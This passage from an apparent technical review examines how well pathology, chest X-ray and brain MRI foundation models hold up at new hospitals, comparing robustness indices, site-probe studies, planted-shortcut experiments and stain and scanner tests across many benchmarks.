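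These values are too pessimistic for an ordinary change of scanner, because they come from noise chosen to do the most harm. The index also mixes robustness with accuracy. A model whose AUROC falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.75 gets the same index, 0.85, as a model whose AUROC stays at 0.85. A pathology encoder could therefore beat a ResNet on this index just by being more accurate on unaltered patches.

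The second experiment comes closer to separating the two. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the data at random into, for example, five parts, and test on each part after training on the other four. Very similar patches can end up in both the training and test data. Yajnik and colleagues instead grouped patches with similar embeddings and put each group into a single part, so the classifier was tested on tissue unlike its training examples. The fall in AUROC from random to dissimilar parts measures how much worse the classifier does on such tissue.

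The average drop in score ranged from 0.02 on a colorectal collection to 0.23 on PanNuke, which covers many tissue types. The larger and mid-sized pathology encoders lost about 0.07 on average, while some ResNets and older pathology encoders lost up to 0.36. This measure compares each model with its own score on a random split, so it is better evidence of robustness than the perturbation index.

But the groups are not hospitals. PanNuke also contains several patches from the same patients and slides, so dividing it at random inflates its scores, and part of the 0.23 comes from removing that inflation. Software had already standardised the colours of the colorectal patches, which may be why the fall was so small.

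#### Diminishing returns from size

Robustness to altered images rose from small to mid-sized encoders and levelled off at roughly 300 to 600 million weights. In the test on dissimilar tissue, the correlation between an encoder's size and its AUROC was 0.22 and not statistically significant. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that further scaling brings diminishing or negative returns.

The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline. Only three of the encoders have more than a billion weights, and the confidence interval for the downward slope includes zero. The encoders also differ in pretraining data and method, so a large encoder's data may explain why it did no better. Campanella and colleagues found something similar in another benchmark, summarised in *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection*. Newer pathology encoders generally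 beat those pretrained on ImageNet, but size made no significant difference.

### External cohorts, and variety against volume

In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test using data from real outside institutions. They compared 19 pathology models on 31 tasks, such as recognising a type of lung cancer or predicting a gene mutation from a slide. For each task, they froze the encoder and trained a second network to combine its patch embeddings into one prediction per patient. They trained these networks only on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection that also supplied pretraining images for several of the encoders. The test patients came from other collections in the US, Germany, Switzerland and Italy.

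CONCH, a vision-language model, had the highest average AUROC at 0.711. Virchow2, which learned from images alone, averaged 0.709. These averages include many hard tasks, such as predicting the spread of a cancer to lymph nodes or other organs, for which even CONCH averaged 0.63.

Models that ranked patients well at a new site did not always give usable yes-or-no predictions there. The supplement to *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* reports that CONCH, at a cut-off of 0.5, was 41% accurate in predicting *KRAS* gene mutations among 2,074 German patients with colorectal cancer. Always predicting "no mutation" would have been 67% accurate.

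Neidlinger and colleagues conclude that the variety of the pretraining data matters more than its volume. The table lists the average AUROC over all 31 tasks for encoders trained on images alone.

| Encoder | Source of pretraining slides | Slides | Tissue sites | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, and institutions in other countries | 3,135,000 | about 175 | 0.71 |
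| Prov-GigaPath | 28 US cancer centres | 171,000 | 31 | 0.69 |
| DinoSSLPath | TCGA and a private collection | 37,000 | – | 0.69 |
| UNI | Two Boston hospitals and a public tissue collection | 100,000 | 20 | 0.68 |
| Virchow | Memorial Sloan Kettering | 1,488,000 | 17 | 0.67 |
| Kaiko | TCGA | 29,000 | 25 | 0.66 |
| Phikon | TCGA | 6,000 | 13 | 0.65 |

The amount of pretraining data alone does not determine how well a model scores. Virchow was trained on 40 times as many slides as DinoSSLPath but scored lower. CONCH, trained on 1.1 million image-caption pairs, also scored higher than BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million, although many of BiomedCLIP's images were not of tissue.

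The case for variety is weaker. The researchers correlated performance with the numbers of slides, patients and tissue sites for each of three kinds of task. Only two of the nine correlations were statistically significant, without correction for multiple tests. In tasks about the appearance of the tissue, performance correlated with the number of tissue sites (0.74) and the number of patients (0.73), though the number of patients is partly a measure of volume. Virchow2 strongly influences the correlation with tissue sites, because its data cover about 175 sites and no other model's cover more than 31. It also has the most slides, so either variety or volume could explain its success.

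The supplement has another measure of variety, Shannon entropy, which is higher when the slides are spread evenly over many tissue types:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of slides from each type. UNI has the highest entropy, 4.03, followed by Virchow2 (3.97), Virchow (3.31) and Prov-GigaPath (2.21). Yet Prov-GigaPath scored slightly higher than UNI. More even coverage of tissue types does not reliably predict better external results, though neither measure counts the variety of scanners or staining laboratories, which may matter more at a new hospital.

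As with the chest X-ray encoders, none of these comparisons varies only the number of hospitals. Virchow and Virchow2 both have 632 million weights, but they differ in training method and in the number, source institutions and magnifications of their training slides.

Neidlinger and colleagues also did not test an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, so their study ranks pathology encoders but does not show what pathology pretraining adds. *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction* (2026) has the same limitation. It trained models on one group of patients, tested them on two others, and found that newer versions of pathology encoders consistently beat older ones.

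### Pathology encoders against encoders trained on photographs

Two studies from 2026 do include such encoders. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) compared Phikon with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k that has the same design and almost the same size. They froze both and trained linear probes to recognise oral cancer.

The researchers divided one public collection into five groups and recoloured four of them with different stain profiles to imitate five hospitals. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. In a separate test, they trained at one microscope magnification and tested at another. The table gives average AUROC.

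| Encoder and training | New stain | New magnification |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, linear probe | 0.801 | 0.588 |
| Transformer, ImageNet-21k, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.672 |
| Phikon, linear probe | 0.879 | 0.573 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.894 | 0.616 |
| Phikon, small network trained on recoloured copies | 0.923 | – |

With the design held fixed, pathology pretraining raised performance by 0.025 under a new stain and lowered it by 0.099 under a new magnification. Phikon's pretraining slides came from many laboratories but only one magnification, so both results fit Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb that pretraining helps with the kinds of variation it covered. The size of the loss is uncertain because Phikon's results at the new magnification had a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs.

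The method of training on the local labels mattered more than the pretraining images. Replacing Phikon's linear probe with a small network trained on recoloured copies of each image raised the score by 0.044. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-18, which has an eighth as many weights as Phikon, also beat Phikon's linear probe on images with a new stain.

Hua and Zhou warn against using results on simulated stains to estimate performance at a real hospital, and their external test shows why. On 150 patients from other institutions, the AUROC of ResNet-18 networks fell from about 0.95 in validation to 0.58 with ordinary training and 0.50 with Hua and Zhou's method. Those images had higher magnification as well as different staining. The external test did not include Phikon, so it cannot show whether pathology pretraining would have prevented the drop.

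Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, used pathology slides to predict a score that doctors normally get from a test of gene activity. A high score means the cancer is more likely to return. They trained on 1,339 patients from North Carolina and tested on 613 patients from elsewhere, in the TCGA dataset. They used twelve pathology encoders, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and DINOv2.

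For separating high-risk patients from the rest, CONCH had the highest AUROC in both groups. It scored 0.809 in North Carolina, where ResNet-50 scored about 0.745, and 0.850 on TCGA, where ResNet-50 scored about 0.770. On the logit scale, CONCH's lead grew from 0.37 to 0.53, as would be expected of a more robust model. Three other pathology encoders also beat ResNet-50 significantly on TCGA. (One of them, CTransPath, had TCGA slides in its pretraining data.)

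The advantage disappeared on TCGA when the models had to predict the exact score instead of the risk group. Eleven of the twelve pathology encoders were significantly better than ResNet-50 in North Carolina, but none was on TCGA. There, even H-optimus-0, the best encoder for this task in North Carolina, had a lower correlation with the true scores than ResNet-50. The patients, slides and encoders were the same in both analyses, so the evidence for added robustness depends on whether the models predict the score or the risk group.

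DINOv2 was also a much stronger baseline than ResNet-50. In North Carolina, CONCH was the only pathology encoder with a significantly higher AUROC than DINOv2. The external significance tests compared the encoders only with ResNet-50. No encoder was significantly better than ResNet-50 at predicting which North Carolina patients' cancers actually returned.

### Why the advantage looks clearer than in retinal imaging

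RETFound and DINOv2 each performed better in half of the external tests of eye disease that Hou and colleagues ran. The benefit seems clearer in pathology and brain MRI.

Pathology developers often pretrain on slides from many hospitals, whereas about 90% of RETFound's fundus photographs came from Moorfields. If variety of hospitals were the main reason, pathology encoders trained at many centres should clearly beat those trained at one or two. The results of Neidlinger and colleagues show no such pattern. Prov-GigaPath, with slides from 28 centres, scored only about 0.01 higher than UNI, which relied mainly on two Boston hospitals. Virchow, trained at a single cancer centre, did slightly better than Kaiko and Phikon, although TCGA gathers slides from many institutions. These encoders differ in other ways, so many-centre pretraining may still help, but it does not explain much of the difference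 between fields. (PathoROB, the benchmark in Kömen, de Jong and Hense (2026), *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tests more directly whether an encoder's features depend on the hospital.)

A shortage of labels explains more of the brain MRI results. The supervised networks in FOMO25 were trained on between 21 and 200 cases, while BrainAgeNeXt, trained on thousands of labelled scans, beat every self-supervised model. But in the breast cancer study, CONCH beat ResNet-50 even with 1,339 patients for training. When Neidlinger and colleagues cut the number of training patients from 300 to 75, the performance of the pathology models all fell by similar amounts. That experiment didn't include an encoder trained on photographs, so it can't show whether the benefit of pathology pretraining grows as labels become scarce.

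Weak baselines are the best-supported explanation. Brain MRI models were compared with networks trained from scratch on a few dozen cases, and pathology encoders mostly with frozen ResNets. RETFound was compared with DINOv2, a much stronger encoder. When pathology studies use stronger baselines, the advantage shrinks. In the oral cancer study, Phikon's lead under a new stain was 0.078 over the frozen ResNet-18 but 0.025 over the ImageNet transformer of its own size, so about two-thirds of the larger lead came from using an older, smaller network as the baseline.

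The same thing happens within retinal imaging, where RETFound's clearest external win, in the Shanghai screening programme, was over two older convolutional networks.

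## Whether pretrained features record which hospital an image came from

External tests measure how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital, but they rarely show why. Before training a classifier on an encoder, researchers can also check whether the encoder's embeddings contain information about which hospital an image came from, which the classifier could use as a shortcut.

One way to test this is to train a probe to predict the hospital from frozen embeddings. If the probe is much more accurate on held-out images than always guessing the most common hospital, the embeddings contain information about the hospital.

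*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain MRI encoders, uses an untrained network as a control and reports that site can be decoded without pretraining. A probe that identifies the site from pretrained features therefore does not show that pretraining put the information there. "Site" in that study covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited, so a probe may rely on differences between hospitals' patients as well as their machines.

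A probe also uses whichever combination of features best separates the hospitals, so it can succeed even if the hospital has little influence on the embedding as a whole. Researchers measure that influence by looking at each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings. If a breast cancer patch's neighbours are mostly breast cancer patches from many hospitals, the embedding mainly reflects biology, but if they are mostly other tissues from the same hospital, it mainly reflects the hospital.

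### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned the neighbour counts into a single number, the robustness index:

index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

They count the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and add up the counts before dividing. PathoROB, a later benchmark from a larger team that includes all three, uses a different formula under the same name:

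index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same biology but come from another hospital, and OS is the number that have other biology but come from the same hospital. PathoROB ignores neighbours that match on both or on neither, because they do not show whether biology or the hospital made the images similar.

Suppose a breast cancer patch has these ten neighbours:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
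|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 4 | 2 |
| Other cancer type | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours share its cancer type and seven share its hospital, so the original index is 6/7, or 0.86. PathoROB's index is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40.

The original index is the ratio SO/OS, while PathoROB's is the share SO/(SO + OS), which cannot exceed 1. Biology dominates when SO is larger than OS, which corresponds to a score above 1 on the original index and above 0.5 on PathoROB's. A score of 0.86 therefore means that the hospital dominates on the original index but that biology dominates on PathoROB's.

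On de Jong and colleagues' images, the ratio would reach only about 4 for an encoder organised entirely by biology and unaffected by the hospital, rather than approach infinity as they write. This is because roughly a quarter of each patch's neighbours would still come from its own hospital by chance. Random embeddings would score about 1.

### Ten pathology encoders

de Jong and colleagues tested ten public pathology encoders on 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five institutions. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h, a successor to UNI, scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74.

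Probes predicted the institution correctly for 93% to 99% of patches, but the cancer type for only 69% to 83%. Virchow2 had a much higher index than Virchow, but probe accuracy for the institution was similar, at 95.7% for Virchow2 and 93.2% for Virchow. The institution was still easy to recover from Virchow2's embeddings, but cancer type had more influence on which patches were close together.

The researchers also looked for the source of classification errors, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the most similar training patches. This let them list the training patches that led to each error. Breast and colon cancer had patches from all five institutions, so if institution made no difference, a fifth of these misleading patches would have come from the same institution as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every encoder.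 For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches came from the same institution.

This is good evidence that the institution affects which patches an encoder places close together. It does not show how many errors would disappear without that effect, because some patches may contain too little information to identify the cancer.

### PathoROB

In PathoROB (*Nature Communications*, June 2026), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders on four datasets with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders.

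In the benchmark's 2025 preprint, as reported in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that co-developed the benchmark, hospitals could be identified from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy, and encoders trained on images with text were among the best performers.

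An encoder's score depends heavily on the dataset. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) recalculates the index for 20 pathology encoders and, for comparison, DINOv2. The table shows some of its results for lymph-node patches from two hospitals (Camelyon) and oesophagus patches from three. The hospital accuracy comes from a nearest-neighbour probe.

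| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Hospital accuracy, Camelyon | Index, Camelyon | Index, oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.960 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.954 |
| H0-mini | 6,093 | 92.6% | 0.741 | 0.935 |
| CONCH | 21,400, plus captions | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.951 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 99.0% | 0.375 | 0.707 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.108 | 0.880 |
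| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 100.0% | 0.013 | 0.624 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 100.0% | 0.009 | 0.772 |
| DINOv2 (base size) | None | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.876 |

UNI scored 0.108 on Camelyon and 0.880 on the oesophagus patches, so an average over datasets can hide a severe weakness. Random embeddings would score 0.5 on Camelyon, and 11 of the 20 pathology encoders scored below that. On the oesophagus patches, which have more tissue types than hospitals, random embeddings would score only about 0.29.

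The link with the amount of training data also has large exceptions. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides but had one of the lowest scores on Camelyon. H0-mini and Phikon are the same size and were both trained on about 43 million patches from some 6,000 TCGA slides, but H0-mini scored 0.741 and Phikon 0.009. H0-mini was trained to imitate H-optimus-0, a larger encoder trained on 500,000 slides, so it may have benefited indirectly from those slides as well as from the different training method. Training with text doesn't guarantee a high score either, since MUSK, another image-text encoder, scored 0.366.

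DINOv2, which learned from everyday photographs, had a higher index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. But its accuracy at separating tumour from normal tissue was 91.9%, compared with 92.6% to 98.8% for the pathology encoders. On a third dataset, with four cancer types from four centres, it scored lower than all but one of the pathology encoders. Pathology pretraining therefore strengthens the biological signal, but in some encoders it strengthens the hospital signal even more.

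#### Effects on diagnosis

Kömen and colleagues also tested the features in prediction, finding similar cases and grouping images. They conclude that less robust features can cause major diagnostic errors. BIFOLD describes one example in which a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

The researchers then tried corrections that leave the encoder unchanged. Stain normalisation recolours the images before the encoder processes them, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings afterwards to reduce differences between centres. These corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors, but Ebbert and Della Corte note that even combining the two did not eliminate the drops in performance.

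de Jong and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. The features that record the hospital probably overlap with those that record disease, and hospitals treat different patients. If one hospital sees more advanced cancers, a correction that makes all hospitals look alike will also remove some of the difference between early and advanced disease. Other groups have changed the encoders themselves: Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the mean index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a gain for every encoder it tested.

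Aignostics, a Berlin company that helped create PathoROB, has a commercial interest in the benchmark and has used it to promote the robustness of its own encoder, Atlas 2. But the code and datasets are public, and Grisi and colleagues, at a different institution, also found large differences between encoders.

### A margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues also found that the index can leave out most of the images. For each encoder, PathoROB finds the number of neighbours at which a nearest-neighbour classifier recognises biology best, then uses the median over all encoders, which is 11 on Camelyon. Most of a patch's 11 closest neighbours share both its tissue class and its hospital, and the formula discards those.

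The first neighbour that counts typically appears at about rank 149 out of 20,400. As a result, only 10% to 46% of patches contribute to an encoder's score on Camelyon, and the contributing patches differ from one encoder to another. Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, uses every patch:

margin = (*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO)

Here *d*_SO is a patch's average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals, and *d*_OS is its average distance to the five nearest patches with different biology from the same hospital. If these distances are 0.20 and 0.30, the margin is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. A negative margin means the hospital influences that patch's position more than biology does.

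On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders. Ranking the encoders by margin gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the index (rank correlation 0.95), so the patches missing from the index did not greatly distort its ranking.

The margin is useful mainly because it identifies the vulnerable patches. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but the share of patches with a margin of zero or less was 12.9% for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH. Even for GenBio-PathFM, the best encoder by this measure, the share was 9.2%. A hospital could check whether these patches are concentrated in one type of cancer, although Grisi and colleagues have not yet tested the margin for that purpose.

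The margin also seems to depend on how subtle the disease is. Four encoders that produce one embedding for a whole prostate biopsy had median margins from −0.41 to 0.26 when the task was to separate cancer from benign tissue. All four medians were negative when the task was to separate six grades of disease. The two tests used different sets of biopsies, so the finer grades may not explain the whole change.

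### Agreement between models on chest X-rays

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared 18 public models by measuring how often two of them chose the same nearest neighbours for a chest X-ray. On 2,500 X-rays from six collections, two models shared an average of 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours. A randomly initialised network shared 3.6% with these models.

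The researchers then asked which factors predicted agreement on a given X-ray. The first column below gives the share of the variation in agreement that each factor explains alone, and the second gives the additional share it explains beyond the other three.

| Factor | Alone | Beyond the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Source collection | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| View, such as front-to-back | 35.9% | 1.7% |
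| Sex and age | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| The 14 findings | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The source collection mattered more than the disease in explaining when models agree with each other. This is weaker evidence of a hospital signature than a low robustness index would be, because the models could agree for reasons other than all grouping images by collection.

The size of a collection also affects agreement. Models agreed most, at 33.4%, on children's X-rays from a Vietnamese hospital, but the sample contained only 38 of these. If two models separated these X-rays from the others and then each picked ten neighbours at random from the remaining 37, they would share 27% of their neighbours on average. Children's chests look different from adults', so the models could separate these X-rays without recognising the hospital.

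Only two of the 18 models, RAD-DINO and TorchXRayVision, were built specifically for chest X-rays, and seven were pathology encoders. The result is therefore better evidence of how general and medical encoders represent chest X-rays than of how specialised ones do.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained probes on ReXGradient-160K, a collection from 79 sites in three US health systems. The probes predicted which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. They predicted which of 37 institutions an image came from with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution.

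The institution was much harder to identify here than in studies that mix public collections, where probes are often almost perfect. There are more institutions to choose from, and some probably share equipment. Public collections also differ in how their creators processed and released the images, so they may be easier to tell apart than two ordinary hospitals.

### Does a model use the hospital information?

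Even if a probe can identify the hospital from a model's features with 98% accuracy, a diagnostic classifier built on the same features may not use that information. The probe and the classifier are trained on different labels, and each gives weight to the features that help predict its own labels.

*PhysioTRACE* (2026) demonstrates this with EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. EEG measures the voltage at each electrode relative to a baseline called a reference, and software can convert a recording from one reference to another. A probe was 93.3% accurate at identifying which of three references a recording used, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

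The researchers then trained two linear classifiers on the same embeddings to detect abnormal recordings. The exposed classifier's training data linked one reference to abnormal recordings, while the control classifier's data kept the reference independent of the diagnosis. They tested both on one normal recording in all three versions. The exposed classifier gave it a 75.9% probability of being abnormal with the linked reference, but 14.0% and 18.5% with the other two. The control classifier's probabilities stayed between 31.6% and 35.6%. The reference was equally recoverable in both cases, but only the exposed classifier relied on it.

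#### When hospital and disease are correlated

Grisi and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on pathology encoders, using a procedure from PathoROB. They trained linear probes to recognise biology while gradually strengthening the correlation between hospital and disease in the training images. They kept the number of images per hospital and per class fixed, and tested on balanced data.

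Their measure of correlation, Cramér's *V*, runs from 0 to 1. With two hospitals and two classes of equal size, it equals the difference in disease frequency between the hospitals. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of images from one hospital and 20% from the other show cancer. At 1, every cancer image comes from the same hospital.

Accuracy fell as the correlation increased, and encoders with lower margins generally lost more accuracy. The rank correlation between an encoder's margin and its resistance to this loss was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets on images from the training hospitals. This rank correlation was lower on images from unseen hospitals, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because other differences between hospitals also affect accuracy there.

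The four whole-biopsy encoders show why a hospital probe alone is a poor guide. To measure the loss, the researchers calculated

loss = (accuracy at *V* = 0 − accuracy at *V*) / (accuracy at *V* = 0 − chance)

and averaged it over the whole range of *V*. The table gives the loss on images from the training hospitals.

| Encoder | Hospital accuracy | Median margin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
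| MOOZY | 99.5% | −0.02 | 6.5% |
| PRISM | 98.7% | 0.26 | 7.8% |
| TITAN | 100.0% | −0.30 | 18.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath (whole-slide version) | 99.5% | −0.41 | 24.5% |

The hospital was almost perfectly recoverable from all four, but Prov-GigaPath's loss was nearly four times MOOZY's. (MOOZY's pretraining data included the collection that supplied these biopsies, which may have helped it.)

How much hospital differences affect predictions depends on the classifier as well as the encoder. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) trained classifiers that combine patch embeddings into one prediction per slide. On breast cancer slides from TCGA, most encoder-classifier combinations performed substantially worse when hospital and label were strongly correlated, but those using the image-text encoders CONCH and KEEP held up well. With the same encoders, attention-based pooling, which learns how much weight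 to give each patch, generally preserved accuracy better than other ways of combining patches.

#### When they are not correlated

Knowing the hospital does not help a classifier predict disease if disease is equally common at every hospital in the local training data, or if all the labelled images come from one hospital. The second condition held in Bouaziz and Chebouba's pneumonia test, where X-ray pretraining improved transfer even though a probe still identified the source of the images 98.9% of the time. Smaller correlations can remain within a hospital, such as the link between portable X-ray machines and sicker patients. Counting diagnoses by scanner and ward would reveal these correlations, but probing the encoder would not.

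Nearest-neighbour methods can be misled by hospital-specific features because they do not learn which features to ignore. In de Jong and colleagues' test, breast and colon cancer each had the same number of patches from every institution, but the neighbours that led to a misclassification came disproportionately from the misclassified patch's own institution. A search for similar cases can have the same problem.

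A classifier can also lose accuracy at a new hospital without using the hospital as a clue to disease. Suppose dark nuclei are a sign of cancer and a new laboratory's stain darkens all nuclei. Even a classifier trained on balanced data could then raise too many false alarms, because the stain changes a feature that is useful for detecting cancer.

How easily an image's source can be identified from an encoder's features does not reliably predict which encoder will generalise best, either. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven encoders on grading prostate cancer, using nine slides from nine patients. The slide was easiest to identify from the features of HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue (90.3% accuracy), yet HistoEncoder also graded slides left out of training most accurately (59.7%). The slide was harder to identify from Virchow2's features (81.0%), but Virchow2's grading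 accuracy on left-out slides was only 47.2%. HistoEncoder's specialised training may have strengthened both the disease signal and the slide signal. All nine slides came from the same institution, so the result concerns differences between slides and patients rather than between hospitals. The ranking might also change with more slides and patients.

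## Experiments with planted shortcuts, controlled image changes and patient subgroups

External tests can't separate the effects of the many differences between two hospitals, but researchers can isolate one difference by changing it themselves. For example, they can plant a cue in the training images or scan the same slide on several machines. They can also compare groups of patients within one hospital.

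### Planted shortcuts

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, tested whether the choice of pretraining images affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. They compared convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet with the same designs pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They fine-tuned both to detect lung masses on NIH chest X-rays and lesions on CT slices.

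Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered a share of the training images that showed disease, ranging from none to all of them. They added a small tag near the upper left corner, smoothed away the finest detail (as scanner software often does), or added faint random noise like that in a low-dose scan. The smoothing and the noise were too slight to see.

They then tested each network twice. In the ordinary test, the alteration was associated with disease, as in training. In the reversed test, it appeared in every healthy image and no diseased ones. PathoROB uses a similar procedure, which strengthens the link between hospital and disease.

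The two kinds of pretraining gave similar scores on the ordinary test. On the reversed CT test, the ImageNet network's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the tag became more strongly linked to disease in training. An AUROC of 0.02 means the network scored a tagged healthy slice above an untagged diseased one 98% of the time. The RadImageNet network's AUROC fell to 0.22. With smoothing, the ImageNet network's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 and the RadImageNet network's from 0.83 to 0.60.

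RadImageNet reduced the reliance on shortcuts, but 0.22 is still far worse than guessing. The most extreme training sets are an unusual test because every diseased image has a tag and no healthy one does. A network can fit those labels using either the lesion or the tag, so the result shows which cue it picks up more easily. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet makes networks sensitive to lettering, because lettering helps them recognise objects such as computer keyboards.

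To test a more realistic confounder, the researchers selected patients instead of altering images. They made women more common among the training cases of atelectasis, then reversed the pattern in the test set. RadImageNet's advantage was smaller in this experiment, by 0.12 AUROC on average, but remained statistically significant. The advantage disappeared when the planted cue was noise in X-rays, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays.

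On the CT slices, networks trained from scratch deteriorated about as much as those pretrained on ImageNet. This fits the rule of thumb from Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pretraining doesn't correct biases in the local data. RadImageNet is a partial exception, but its medical content may not be the only reason, because its networks were also fine-tuned for about twice as long before they stopped improving (141 passes through the data versus 72). The X-ray results for lung masses are imprecise because the test had only 83 images, about 25 of them with a mass.

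### Newer encoders and shortcuts in real X-rays

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with encoders such as DINOv2 or RAD-DINO. Juodelyte and colleagues expected transformers to behave like their convolutional networks but did not test any.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides indirect evidence. An attention head is a component that sets how much weight a transformer gives to each part of an image. In each of three transformers, the study identified a head that concentrated on annotations near the edge of the image instead of the lungs in 62% to 88% of 200 chest X-rays. But a transformer has many heads, so one head's strong response to annotations does not show that the diagnosis depends on them.

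Chest drains are a natural version of the planted tag. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a classifier can score well by detecting the tube instead of the disease. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six image-text models without local training. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a version of the area under the precision-recall curve that adjusts for how common the disease is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but it was close to chance on most findings, so this is weak evidence that it ignores drains. Because the models had no local labels to learn from, the five probably learned the shortcut in pretraining, though the pneumothoraxes with drains may also have been easier to see.

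Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap between images with and without drains. They froze the image encoder of MedCLIP, one of the same six models, and trained linear probes on NIH labels. AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They cite an older study in which a DenseNet trained on the same collection scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

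The drain labels are too poor to support the large gain in robustness from pretraining that these results suggest. Software labelled the X-rays without pneumothorax and marked 46% of them as having a drain, which seems implausibly high. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays and found drains in three that the software had marked as having none. The design also hides part of the effect. In the group with drains, the X-rays without pneumothorax supposedly had drains too, so a drain could not help the classifier separate the two classes.

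Image generators can remove the need for such labels. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves unrelated anatomy unchanged. Tests with these edited images showed that leading foundation models often use one disease as a shortcut for another. Training on edited images improved AUROC by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% in external tests for five of six diseases. The external gains suggest that at least some of what the models learned from synthetic changes also applies to real X-rays from elsewhere.

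### The same tissue under different stains and scanners

In pathology, researchers can change the actual stain or scanner instead of simulating the change in software. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, did this for sarcomas (rare cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. They trained classifiers to recognise 14 tumour types on slides that the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England had stained and scanned on an Aperio machine.

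Their main accuracy test was an ordinary external test on 813 slides from other patients. These slides came from a larger set that 74 institutions had stained, but the scanner was still the Aperio. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses. The ResNet-50 had no pretraining on pathology images.

| Model | Home laboratory | Many laboratories | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
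| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation (Google) | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

This is some of the better evidence that pathology pretraining adds robustness. All six pretrained models lost less accuracy than the ResNet-50, even on the logit scale, so their higher overall accuracy doesn't explain the difference. However, the ResNet-50 is a weak baseline, as in other pathology studies. Some encoders also seem much more robust than others with nearly the same internal accuracy. Virchow and Path Foundation were one point apart on the home slides but 12 points apart on the others.

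Adding 121 slides from the outside laboratories to the training set significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and the ResNet-50. The gains for Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, which had lost the least, were not significant.

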